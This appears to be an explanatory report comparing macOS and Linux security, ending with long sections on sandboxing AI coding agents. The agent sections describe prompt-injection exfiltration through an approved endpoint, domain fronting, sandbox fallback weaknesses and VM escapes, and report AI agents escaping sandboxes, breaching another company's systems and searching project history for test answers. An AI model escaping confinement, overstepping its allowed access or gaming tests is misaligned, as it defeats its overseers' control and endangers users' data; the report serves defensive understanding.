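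Apple can also reveal a fix before most users receive it. MacRumors (2026) notes that fixes released on 17 August had already appeared in test versions of macOS 27. An attacker can compare two versions to see what changed. ironPeak did this with another Calif flaw, which Apple had fixed in macOS 26.5, and found that the whole fix was two machine instructions.

The August update was Apple's third security release in three weeks. It fixed 29 flaws, and OpenAI's Codex Security received credit for nine of them. An urgent release earlier that month fixed a flaw that might let someone on the network into Screen Sharing without valid credentials, according to Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026). Macs that could run only the older Sequoia or Sonoma versions received no update on 17 August.

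A fix protects only those who install it. Jamf's *Mac Security 360* (2026) draws on more than 150,000 devices, mostly at companies that use Jamf to manage them. 9to5Mac reports that 41% of the devices had a critically outdated operating system. There seems to be no similar figure for Linux desktops, so we can compare the two systems only up to the release of a fix.

### Why vulnerability counts mislead

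In the first half of 2026, Linux received 2,308 CVE numbers, Microsoft 843 and Apple 284, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026). Linux's count is about eight times the count for all of Apple's products together, but most of the difference is probably due to how each organisation counts flaws.

Since February 2024, the Linux kernel project has assigned its own CVE numbers. The kernel documentation page *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this often isn't clear when the bug is fixed. The project's CVE team therefore assigns a number to any fix it identifies as possibly relevant to security, without first establishing that the flaw is exploitable. It leaves users to work out which flaws affect their computers, and warns that many won't.

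The kernel's developers used to avoid CVE numbers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, wrote that the project went from issuing none to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025 (LWN, *Kroah-Hartman*). The increase reflects this change in practice rather than a sudden decline in the kernel's quality.

Apple appears to number its fixes more selectively. Its July list credits outside researchers for almost every fix, so the count may omit flaws that Apple's own staff found and fixed. The two totals also cover different software. Apple's includes iPhones and Safari, while the Linux total includes drivers for hardware that Alice doesn't own but omits her desktop environment and browser. If one in ten of the Linux numbers applied to her laptop, the total would fall to about 231, below Apple's 284. That comparison wouldn't be fair either, because many of the 284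 flaws don't affect Macs.

Official descriptions can also be misleading. Apple's entry for one of the flaws Calif exploited to become root mentions only "unexpected system termination", or a crash.

AI has pushed the Linux CVE count higher still. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) gives an average of about 500 CVEs fixed per version in the 6.x series, more than 1,000 in Linux 7.0 and 1,500 in Linux 7.2. By September the figure per version was close to 2,000. Most of the newly found flaws are low-priority and often in old or obscure drivers, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026).

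A sudden jump in the number of CVEs can have a mundane cause. In July 2026, the Linux kernel project published 432 CVEs in two days. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* quotes Kroah-Hartman as explaining that the team was clearing a backlog after six weeks of conferences and holidays. He also expected it to take at least 18 months to catch up with the flaws that language models were finding.

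Kroah-Hartman argues that a high count reflects responsible reporting. Each flaw counted has normally been fixed, so a rising count may mean that the kernel is getting safer. It may also mean that the kernel contained far more flaws than people thought, and the count can't show how many remain.

Assigning CVE numbers to so many fixes can also hide the dangerous ones. Solar Designer found that the kernel team gave severity scores to 168 CVEs on 25 April, four days before Copy Fail became public. Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10, and the others scored between 7.1 and 9.8. He called the result "usual noise, with little signal". The kernel project advises installing every update instead of choosing individual fixes. This suits Alice, whose distribution sends her complete kernels, but is harder for a company that has to test each update first.

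AI may help with the sorting too. A message published by Openwall (2026) describes how Claude models went through 481 new kernel CVEs. A quick look at each flaw's basic information was enough to set aside 214 as clearly not urgent. The models then read the fixes for the other 267, and the author found no "universal emergency" among those that remained after the closer checks.

CISA's catalogue is a better guide to danger because it lists only flaws that attackers have used. In April 2026 it contained more than 20 Linux kernel flaws, according to Tenable. But Linux runs most of the world's servers, and the catalogue doesn't separate attacks on them from attacks on people like Alice.

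### What prices can reveal

Prices could in principle measure security better than counts. If a working attack on macOS costs more than one on Linux, macOS may be harder to break. But the price also depends on demand. Suppose either attack takes an expert a month to develop, but ten buyers want the Mac attack and only one wants the Linux one. The Mac attack will probably cost more even though it is no harder to develop.

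Exploit brokers rarely publish what they pay, and no current public list seems to compare equivalent attacks on macOS and desktop Linux. Apple offers rewards of $5,000 or $10,000 for TCC bypasses, but those are only one buyer's prices. They have no equivalent on a traditional Linux desktop, where any program Alice runs can already read her browser cookies without an exploit.

MacTech (2025) summarises a report by Moonlock, a Mac security business owned by the software company MacPaw. According to the report, the price of renting a basic Mac stealer, malware that collects passwords and other valuable data, had fallen from $3,000 to $1,000 a month. The report also describes growing competition among criminals, so the lower price doesn't necessarily mean that Macs have become easier to rob. Most of these programs rely on tricking the owner, so the rental price isn't the price of an exploit.

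### How malware gets onto Macs

TecStudio's *Bitdefender vê alta de adware e alerta para golpes no macOS* (2026) summarises the antivirus company Bitdefender's analysis of more than 1.5 billion security events. Web content and documents, including phishing pages and fake browser warnings, made up about 45% of detections on Macs. Many attacks did not exploit a flaw in macOS. Bitdefender also found malware that had passed Apple's notarization.

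Moonlock's *Mid-2026 macOS threat report* (2026) identifies ClickFix as the most common way malware gets onto Macs. In a ClickFix attack, a web page pretends to offer an AI tool or a software update, or to check that the visitor is human, and tells the visitor to paste a command into Terminal. The command downloads and runs the malware. Microsoft's *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026) describes ClickFix infections in which the command used curl, which skips most of Gatekeeper's checks.

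In macOS 26.4, Apple added a warning that appears when someone pastes a suspicious command into Terminal. About two weeks later, Jamf documented an attack that avoided the warning, according to 9to5Mac. A fake Apple web page opened Script Editor, another program included with macOS, with a malicious script already filled in.

Apple's defences seem to have made some attacks harder. The Center for Internet Security's *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users* reports that the attackers behind MacSync switched from ordinary machine-code programs to scripts in February 2026. The security company Sophos concluded that they switched because macOS and security tools had made the older method less effective. This is more informative than a count of detections, though Sophos had to infer the attackers' motive.

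Nobody seems to have measured what share of successful Mac infections depends on persuading the owner, but the evidence suggests it is large. If so, many attacks would also work on Linux, where Alice could just as easily paste a malicious command into a terminal. On a Mac, TCC might still limit what the command could read, unless she had given Terminal Full Disk Access or approved the malware's requests.

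The vendors disagree about what kind of malware is growing. Bitdefender found that, excluding web content, adware rose from 22.6% to 34.4% of detections and trojans fell from 51.8% to 45.2%. Jamf found that trojans rose from 17% of Mac malware in 2024 to 50% in 2025. Atomic Stealer made up 77% of the trojans, or about 39% of all Mac malware that Jamf detected.

The figures may disagree partly because they cover different customers and periods and label malware differently. Jamf, for example, counts Atomic Stealer as a trojan, although it steals data and could as easily belong in Jamf's separate category for stealers. All these figures are shares, which can rise while the number of infections falls. Counts of malware variants can exaggerate the number of distinct programs, because criminals use automated tools to generate hundreds of versions of the same one.

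These companies also sell security products and benefit if Mac owners are worried. This may influence which findings they emphasise, though it doesn't make their data false. For example, the first figure in MacTech's summary is a 67% rise in backdoor variants, which doesn't measure how many people found one on their Mac.

### Market share and the missing Linux data

A system with more malware isn't necessarily less secure. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of 100 million Macs and 1 in 500 of 20 million Linux desktops were infected each year. That would be 100,000 Macs and 40,000 Linux desktops, even though each Mac was half as likely to be infected. Jamf reports that the Mac's market share grew by 16.4% in 2025, which makes writing malware for it more profitable whether or not its defences change.

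Surfshark (2026), which sells antivirus software, published figures that account for the number of users. From January to July 2026, Windows users accounted for 66% of its active users and 92% of its 391,000 detections, so they had about six times as many detections per person as other users. This still doesn't isolate the effect of the operating system, because people on different systems may install different software and take different risks. A similar calculation for desktop Linux would need infection data from a large group of Linux users, which none of these vendors publishes.

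Isolated cases show that malware for desktop Linux exists. In 2023, the security company Kaspersky reported that the website of Free Download Manager had sent some Linux users to a malicious package between 2020 and 2022. The package stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials. In July 2025, Arch Linux removed several packages from a collection to which any user can contribute, because they installed a remote-control program. The npm worms also stole from developers on Linux.

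The small number of reports doesn't by itself establish that Linux desktops are infected less often. The malicious Free Download Manager package was available for about two years, and no public warning appeared until after it was gone. Desktop Linux has few users, and few of them run antivirus software, so an attack can go unnoticed for longer. Infections may still be rarer on Linux desktops, because criminals have less to gain and official packages are comparatively safe.

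### A verdict for each measure

| Measure | Verdict | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by default | macOS is better, although both leave SSH keys open | Strong; anyone can reproduce it |
| Kernel flaws | No clear winner; the newest Macs have extra protection against memory errors | Strong that both have serious flaws, weak for ranking them |
| Speed of patching | Linux developers fixed their flaw sooner; Apple delivered its fix to users more evenly | Weak; mainly two cases |
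| Published vulnerabilities | No verdict, because the two organisations count different things | Strong that the raw totals mislead |
| Exploit prices | No verdict | Very weak; no matching prices |
| Malware in use | Vendors document much more on Macs; the risk per computer is unknown | Moderate for Macs, very weak for desktop Linux |

Nobody appears to have followed similar macOS and Linux users to compare how often their computers get infected or how long they take to install a kernel fix. There is also no public test in which the same experts, with the same AI models and budget, tried to become root on current versions of both systems. The easiest comparison would be to run one harmless test program on new installations of macOS and several Linux distributions, and record which private files it could read without a permission prompt.

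## How do macOS and Linux confine AI agents?

Suppose Alice finds a bug in the photo tool, downloads its source code and asks an AI agent to fix it. The agent runs in her terminal under her account. On an ordinary Linux desktop it can read everything she can, and on a Mac it has whatever access she has given to Terminal. The best-known coding agents can confine their commands with the same kernel features that confine other programs. But their default settings restrict what a command can change much more than what it can read, and parts of an agent may run outside the sandbox.

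### Why agents strain the account model

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, the harness, which connects the model to Alice's computer. The harness sends the model her request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that it has finished.

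Nobody has reviewed these commands in advance, and prompt injection can change which command the agent runs next. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of unusual instructions in a README, the file that introduces a project to programmers.

Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions.

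A fixed list of permissions doesn't suit an AI agent well. Wang and Zheng, who built the agent sandbox Sandlock, describe an agent that installs a project's packages and then runs its tests. The installation needs network access and permission to write to the packages folder, but the tests should have neither. A single set of rules for the whole session would have to allow both during the tests too. Many tasks also combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who controls the content may get the agent to send them the private data.

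*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the harness to a kernel and the model to an untrusted user. Tool calls then correspond to system calls, and the harness has to check each one. The study covered four general-purpose agents, including the popular OpenClaw, which can handle email and calendars and install extensions written by strangers. All four processed input and checked file access at the same privilege level, so an attacker who takes over the agent's process can skip the check. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they considered more tightly controlled.

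Training makes harmful commands rarer. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic says it catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour, which leaves about one case in six to other safeguards.

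### Three designs

Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox built with Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code itself enforces permission rules on its built-in tools for reading and editing files. MCP servers, helper programs that connect an agent to other services, run with the user's full access.

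Two defaults make the Claude Code sandbox easier to bypass. If it can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can retry it outside, which normally requires the user's approval or a review by the second model. Alice can switch off both behaviours in the settings.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. These commands can change files in the project folder (the "workspace") and in temporary folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that network access is off unless the user enables it.

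Codex also uses Seatbelt on macOS. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux design in which Landlock restricted file access and seccomp blocked the network. OpenAI's *Permissions* now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the main method, with Landlock as a fallback. If the platform can't enforce the chosen rules, Codex refuses to run the command. A missing component therefore interrupts Alice's work, but this default is safer than Claude Code's, which lets commands run unconfined.

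Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is for people who cannot be expected to judge shell commands. It runs code in a Linux virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the VM, which could access only the folder the user had selected and a settings folder. The user's passwords and tokens stayed outside the VM. But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork was unusable and the agent could not help find the fault.

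Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the VM. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands and any code the agent writes still run in the VM, while the harness reads and writes files in the connected folders directly. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still confines the code. That is reasonable for hostile code, which can't reach the harness from inside the VM. But a mistake in the harness's own file checks can now expose the rest of Alice's files, whereas the original design would have contained such a mistake.

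### One command under each design

Suppose the agent runs the photo tool's tests with the command "npm test". An attacker has hijacked one of the project's packages, so the tests also try to read Alice's SSH key, add a line to the startup file in her home folder that her shell runs, and send the key to the attacker's server. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the following happens:

1. The harness sets the limits before the command starts. On a Mac it applies a Seatbelt profile. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the files and a network namespace with no outside connection.
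2. The command reads the SSH key successfully. By default, it can read almost the whole computer, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block.
3. The command tries to change the startup file. The file is outside the project, so the kernel refuses.
4. The command tries to contact the attacker's server directly and fails. Its only way out is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections to approved servers.
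5. If the command uses the proxy, the proxy checks the server's name against a list that starts empty. In the ordinary mode, Claude Code then asks Alice whether to allow the connection. If she declines, the key stays on her computer.

The key is therefore safe only as long as the network limit holds and Alice gives the right answer. She can add a second barrier with a setting from Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, which blocks her home folder except for the project:

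```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The dot stands for the project folder if she saves this in the project's own settings. The rule applies to shell commands but not to the harness's file-reading tool, which needs a separate permission rule.

The table compares what the same command can do under each design.

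| | No sandbox | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex, default settings | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Alice's SSH key | Yes | Yes, unless she blocks it | Yes, unless she blocks it | No, unless she connects that folder |
| Change the project | Yes | Yes, except some protected files | Yes, except some protected files | Yes, if she connects it with write access |
| Change her shell's startup file | Yes | No | No | No, unless she connects her home folder |
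| Contact a new server | Yes | Through the proxy, after approval | No | Only if the VM's network filter allows it |
| Limits on the agent's own file tools | Rules in the harness, if any | Rules in the harness | The sandbox | Rules in the harness |

All these designs let the agent damage the project, because it has to edit the code. If it adds a harmful line to a build script and Alice later runs the script herself, the line runs with her full access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to its own settings and to some files that other programs run automatically, such as Git hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain moments). It can't protect every script in the project without stopping the agent from doing its job.

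Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that isolation also doesn't change what the model receives. If the agent reads a confidential file, the harness sends its contents to Anthropic or another model provider, even if the computer blocks every other destination.

### An approved destination grants all its functions

Cowork's VM limited network traffic to a list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher found that an attacker could use that service to get data out. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address.

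Anthropic concluded that each entry on the list was a "capability grant", though it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Approving a server grants access to every function it offers, including uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic fixed the problem with another proxy inside the VM, which passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to that VM. The hypervisor had worked as intended, and the weak point was the earlier proxy, which Anthropic had written itself.

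The same problem affects any site where strangers can have accounts. If Alice approves github.com so the agent can download code, a hostile command may be able to upload her files to an attacker's project there. OpenAI warns that its network rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

A proxy that checks only the server's name can also be wrong about the destination. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy relies on the name the command supplies. In a technique called domain fronting, the command gives the proxy the name of an approved server but addresses the encrypted request to a different site served by the same provider. To detect this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires the programs in the sandbox to trust its certificate.

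Alice can reduce the harm by keeping credentials away from the agent. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the real token to approved requests. Claude Code can similarly give commands a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real token in outgoing requests. An attacker who steals the placeholder gets nothing usable, but a hostile command can still misuse the account through the proxy while the session lasts, much as the photo tool could use an SSH agent without seeing the key.

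### Fewer prompts and one failed exercise

Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Users had approved roughly 93% of prompts, so they would have refused few of the ones the sandbox removed, and they may pay more attention to those that remain. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

In an internal exercise, Anthropic's agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 trials. Network and file limits would have prevented this. The trials all repeated one scenario, so they don't measure how often agents fail in general, but they show why Alice shouldn't rely on the model to recognise a harmful request. She also shouldn't assume that turning on the sandbox provides both limits, because Claude Code's default settings leave credential files readable.

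Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent can send out any key it reads. Without file limits, it can change a program that runs outside the sandbox and use it to reach the network.

### A sandbox for many short commands

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a sandbox that is noticeably slow to start delays its work. Sandlock aims to reduce this delay on Linux and does not require root, containers or namespaces. It passes fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read, to Landlock or seccomp, and the kernel enforces them directly. A supervisor program outside the sandbox handles rules that depend on the details of a request.

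Suppose a command may connect only to one package registry:

1. The command makes the system call to connect. Its seccomp filter pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory and looks for it on the list of permitted addresses.
3. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself with its own copy of the address. If not, it returns an error.

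A seccomp filter alone couldn't check the address, because it can't read the memory where the address is stored. The supervisor makes the connection itself because, if it let the original call continue, another part of the command could change the address after the supervisor had approved it.

The harness can also tighten the rules during a task, for example by cutting off network access when the tests begin. It can divide the task into stages, so that one stage reads a private file without network access and another uses the network without access to the file. This breaks up the lethal trifecta, but only if the developer divides the task well. Sandlock doesn't check what one stage passes to the next, so a hijacked first stage could still pass the private data to the stage with network access. Sandlock can also hold back a command's changes to files until the user accepts or discards them.

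On one Linux computer, Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, for a total of about 6. A new Docker container took roughly a quarter of a second, about 44 times as long. At those rates, 60 commands would take about 0.4 seconds with Sandlock and 16 seconds with a new Docker container for each, although an agent that reuses one container would avoid much of the difference.

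Sandlock hardly slowed a running program. The database Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in the sandbox and 75,500 without it, while in Docker it reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. When the supervisor had to check each network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The added delay would be negligible for an agent, since a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

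There is less evidence about Sandlock's security. It passed all ten of its developers' tests, which covered reading and writing files, connecting to servers, separating stages, and limiting memory and the number of processes. These tests checked whether the rules worked but did not include attempts to break them. Wang and Zheng also exclude kernel flaws from the threats they consider, and they recommend a small VM when several hostile parties share a computer.

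### How many people use a sandbox?

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 38.2% were using a sandbox, 10.3% had stopped using one and 51.5% had never used one. The convenience sample came from the researcher's professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be considerably lower among agent users in general.

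The answers suggest some confusion about what counts as a sandbox. Of the 35 people who said they had never used one, seven said one reason was that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all seven had it turned on, the number of sandbox users would rise from 26 to 33 of 68, or 48.5%. But 87% of the agent users surveyed used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have had less protection than they thought.

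Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, which was the most common reason. Sandboxing by default would help these people more than better software they have to find and install. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about having to set up their tools and logins again, eight about networking and seven about sharing files.

In response to these complaints, Prasakis built SideKernel, a small Linux VM for running Claude Code on a Mac. The VM opens with the current project folder already connected, and a proxy outside it supplies the agent's credentials. In 23 tests of convenience features, SideKernel and the free product Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while three other VM sandboxes passed 12. Prasakis acknowledges the bias in being both the developer and the only tester, and says SideKernel has not had a formal security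 review.

### Which system is the better host?

Linux gives developers a better foundation than macOS for confining a single command. Landlock and seccomp are documented and work without root, and developers can combine them in new sandboxes such as Sandlock. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex depend on Seatbelt. Apple has not fully documented Seatbelt and has deprecated its command.

For Alice, though, Seatbelt is easier to use because it comes with every Mac. On Linux she may have to install bubblewrap, and recent versions of Ubuntu restrict the user namespaces that it needs. OpenAI suggests a command that lifts this restriction for every program. Anthropic's AppArmor profile is the safer choice because it lifts the restriction only for bubblewrap.

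Each sandbox has gaps. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block local sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Without the filter, a command may be able to reach Docker's control socket if Alice's account can use it, and so in effect control the computer. Linux is also weaker at protecting files that don't exist yet. When Alice runs the whole agent in Anthropic's sandbox, macOS checks each write as it happens, so it protects even a Git hook in a project created during the session. Linux uses a list made at the start, which doesn't cover such files.

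More of a programmer's usual tools fail inside the sandbox on a Mac than on Linux. Git can't connect over SSH in Claude Code's macOS sandbox, but it can on Linux once Alice approves the server. Some common tools for managing GitHub and cloud services may also fail to verify certificates under Seatbelt. One of Anthropic's remedies is to run these tools outside the sandbox, where they have Alice's full access and their stored credentials.

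macOS does offer some protection if the agent has no sandbox or leaves it. TCC may still stop the agent from reading Alice's email, for example, whereas a typical Linux desktop has no such barrier. Because this depends on Terminal's own permissions, she could start agents from a second terminal application to which she has never given Full Disk Access.

If Alice wants to confine the whole agent, Linux can run it in a container directly on the existing kernel. This is quick and uses little memory, but a kernel flaw may let the agent escape. gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself before they reach the real kernel, protects better than a container but less well than a VM. It can make work that opens and closes many files 10 to 200 times slower, which would be a problem for a large software build.

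Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac they run inside a VM. Apple provides a framework for creating macOS and Linux VMs, and a separate tool for containers. The VM uses more memory and adds startup time, but it also puts a second kernel between the agent and the user's files. Linux supports VMs too, so this advantage isn't unique to the Mac. A VM also hides the agent's activity from security software on the main system, which is a problem for companies that have to monitor their computers.

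A Linux VM on a Mac can't test native Mac applications. Confined agents may also have trouble using the graphics processor, which speeds up local AI models. In the Apple forum thread *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a user describes a Codex workflow that transcribes speech with MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. MLX couldn't access the graphics processor inside the sandbox but worked once the user approved running it outside. The user couldn't tell which part of the system caused the failure. This is only one case, but it illustrates a common conflict in which one blocked device forces the user to choose between confining the agent and letting it work unattended.

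The table matches these options to several uses.

| Use | Suitable choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding while Alice watches | The agent's own sandbox on either system, with her home folder blocked | Easy to set up, and covers most commands |
| Unattended work on code | The whole agent in a container on Linux, or in a VM on either system | Claude Code's command sandbox leaves its file tools and helper programs outside |
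| Building a new agent that runs many short commands | Linux with Landlock and seccomp | Documented tools that start quickly |
| Work on an unfamiliar or suspicious project | A VM on either system, without Alice's credentials | A separate kernel and few files to steal |
| Building and testing Mac applications | Seatbelt or a macOS VM | A Linux VM can't run them |
| Running AI models on a Mac's graphics processor | A trusted command outside the sandbox, or a separate Mac | The sandbox may block the graphics processor |

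A command that runs outside the sandbox is safe only if the agent can't change it. If the transcription script is in the project folder, the agent can rewrite it and then run the new version with Alice's full access. She should keep the script somewhere the agent can't write, and make sure it doesn't run any files from the project. The forum user's alternative was a separate Mac with only the agent's tools and replaceable data on it. This limits what the agent can destroy, but the agent can still misuse any account Alice logs in to on that Mac, so she should give it tokens that cover only the project.

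## Will these protections hold against agents that can find kernel flaws?

Claude Code's sandbox, a Flatpak and a Linux container all depend on the kernel they share with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape them. AI helped people find Copy Fail in Linux and the macOS flaws behind Calif's exploit, so the agent in Alice's sandbox might find such a flaw itself.

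The protections should mostly hold against an agent that makes mistakes. A sandbox on a shared kernel is weak against a capable agent that is trying to get out, and even an ordinary virtual machine (VM) may fail to contain it.

### Careless, misled or trying to get out

A careless agent misreads Alice's request and tries to delete the wrong folder. A sandbox stops it easily, because the agent isn't looking for a way around the limits.

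A stronger barrier doesn't stop an agent misled by prompt injection from doing a lot of harm with access it already has, for example by uploading Alice's documents to an approved site.

An agent trying to get out looks for flaws in the barrier itself, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI got past their limits and into another company's systems, and mentions similar incidents at Anthropic. Just Security describes the OpenAI agents' motive as "a dogged pursuit of a narrow evaluation task". Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had turned off the model's usual safeguards for the test. The case therefore doesn't show how often an agent like Alice's would behave this way. But the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI),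 an industry group, expects that capable agents exploring their environment will also explore its boundaries.

Prasakis designed SideKernel on the assumption that the agent is hostile, for whatever reason, and has full privileges inside the sandbox. That is a sensible way to design a barrier, but the cause still matters to Alice when she decides what to fix first. A better barrier does little to stop a misled agent that can do harm without leaving the sandbox.

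### How much code the agent can attack

A seccomp filter can block some of a sandboxed agent's system calls, but the rest still run code in a very large kernel. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them". gVisor reduces this exposure but still runs on the host's operating system, so *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks its isolation below that of a full VM.

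An agent that takes over the kernel inside a VM (the guest kernel) needs another flaw to get out of the VM. That flaw must be in the host's kernel or in the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the VM's disk, network card and other devices.

These monitors differ greatly in size. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) puts QEMU, a common monitor on Linux, at more than 1.4 million lines of code, and Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, at 50,000. Firecracker has no simulated display, speakers or USB ports, so an agent can't exploit a flaw in any of them. Its developers also wrote it in Rust, a memory-safe language. But Firecracker relies on the Linux kernel to run its VMs, and using a smaller monitor doesn't make that part of the kernel any smaller.

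| Isolation | What must work correctly | Code the agent can reach | What a flaw in the nearest kernel gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on a shared kernel | The computer's own kernel and the sandbox's rules | Every system call the rules leave open | Possibly the whole computer |
| Ordinary VM | The hypervisor, the host kernel and a large monitor | Many simulated devices, plus anything shared with the host | Control of the VM |
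| Minimal VM | The hypervisor, the host kernel and a small monitor | A few simulated devices, plus anything shared with the host | Control of the VM |
| Separate machine | The network equipment and the other computers' own defences | Services that other computers offer over the network | Control of that machine |

Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than minimal VMs, but considers the comparison with Seatbelt harder to settle, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also uses it to enforce a policy. A separate kernel doesn't stop every leak. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how information can leak between containers or VMs through the memory a computer uses to cache files from a shared disk.

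Stronger isolation also makes the agent less useful. *ClawLess* (2026) points out that a hardware boundary hinders tasks that involve the host. If Alice wants an agent to tidy her Documents folder, she has to share that folder with it, and the VM can't protect the files she shares.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose Alice runs an agent in a Landlock sandbox inside a container, and an attacker gets through each layer 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attacker gets through both 10% × 10% = 1% of the time.

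But one kernel enforces both layers. Suppose a common kernel flaw accounts for half of each layer's failures:

1. The common flaw defeats both layers 5% of the time.
2. In the other 95% of cases, each layer fails for reasons of its own about 5.3% of the time (5/95). Both do so together in about 0.28% of these cases.
3. The total is 5% + 0.95 × 0.28%, or about 5.3%.

The second layer therefore cuts the risk roughly in half, though Alice might have expected it to cut the risk by 90%. Adding more layers on the same kernel could never bring the risk below 5%.

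A layer that depends on different code helps more. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's VM, two sit outside the guest kernel, and Anthropic expects them to hold even if an agent becomes root inside the VM. The other four depend on the guest, so a single flaw there might defeat them all. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in *The Defender's Window* that the company is designing systems in which several independent controls must fail at once to cause a catastrophe. It is hard to know, however, whether controls really are independent.

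Percentages like these also describe accidents better than deliberate attempts, because an agent that is trying to get out can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the agent has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Once it has a reliable exploit, its chance per attempt is much higher than 1%.

### Is sandboxing enough?

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that when a tester told an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills to break out, it escaped an ordinary VM three times but did not escape a minimal one.

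In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier said that containing an agent in a virtual machine "won't work." He quoted the company's explanation that an off-the-shelf VM has too much attack surface. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked more broadly whether sandboxing is enough, and said he was mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

The test supports a narrower claim than Schneier's. It involved one model and one computer, and the model succeeded against an ordinary VM. Trail of Bits recommends minimal VMs, though it adds that the model might have escaped from one given more time. The Stack reports a similar view, that minimal VMs make escape much harder but not impossible. An ordinary VM is a poor choice for testing a model's hacking skills, but it still protects Alice much better than no VM against a hijacked npm package, whose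 author probably hasn't prepared an attack on her hypervisor.

Anthropic draws a different lesson from the failure of Cowork's proxy. It has found hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor dependable across its products. It says this is because skilled attackers had been testing these standard components long before AI agents existed. OpenAI's disclosures partly fit this view. According to The Stack, the weakness was in a service that OpenAI had deliberately let the agents use, not in the design of the sandboxes.

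Anthropic's record, first published in May 2026, three months before the VM test, is good evidence of which parts tend to fail first. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a capable agent concentrates on the hypervisor, because most agents in ordinary use have no reason to do so. If developers repair the weak proxies, an agent still trying to get out will have more reason to attack the standard components.

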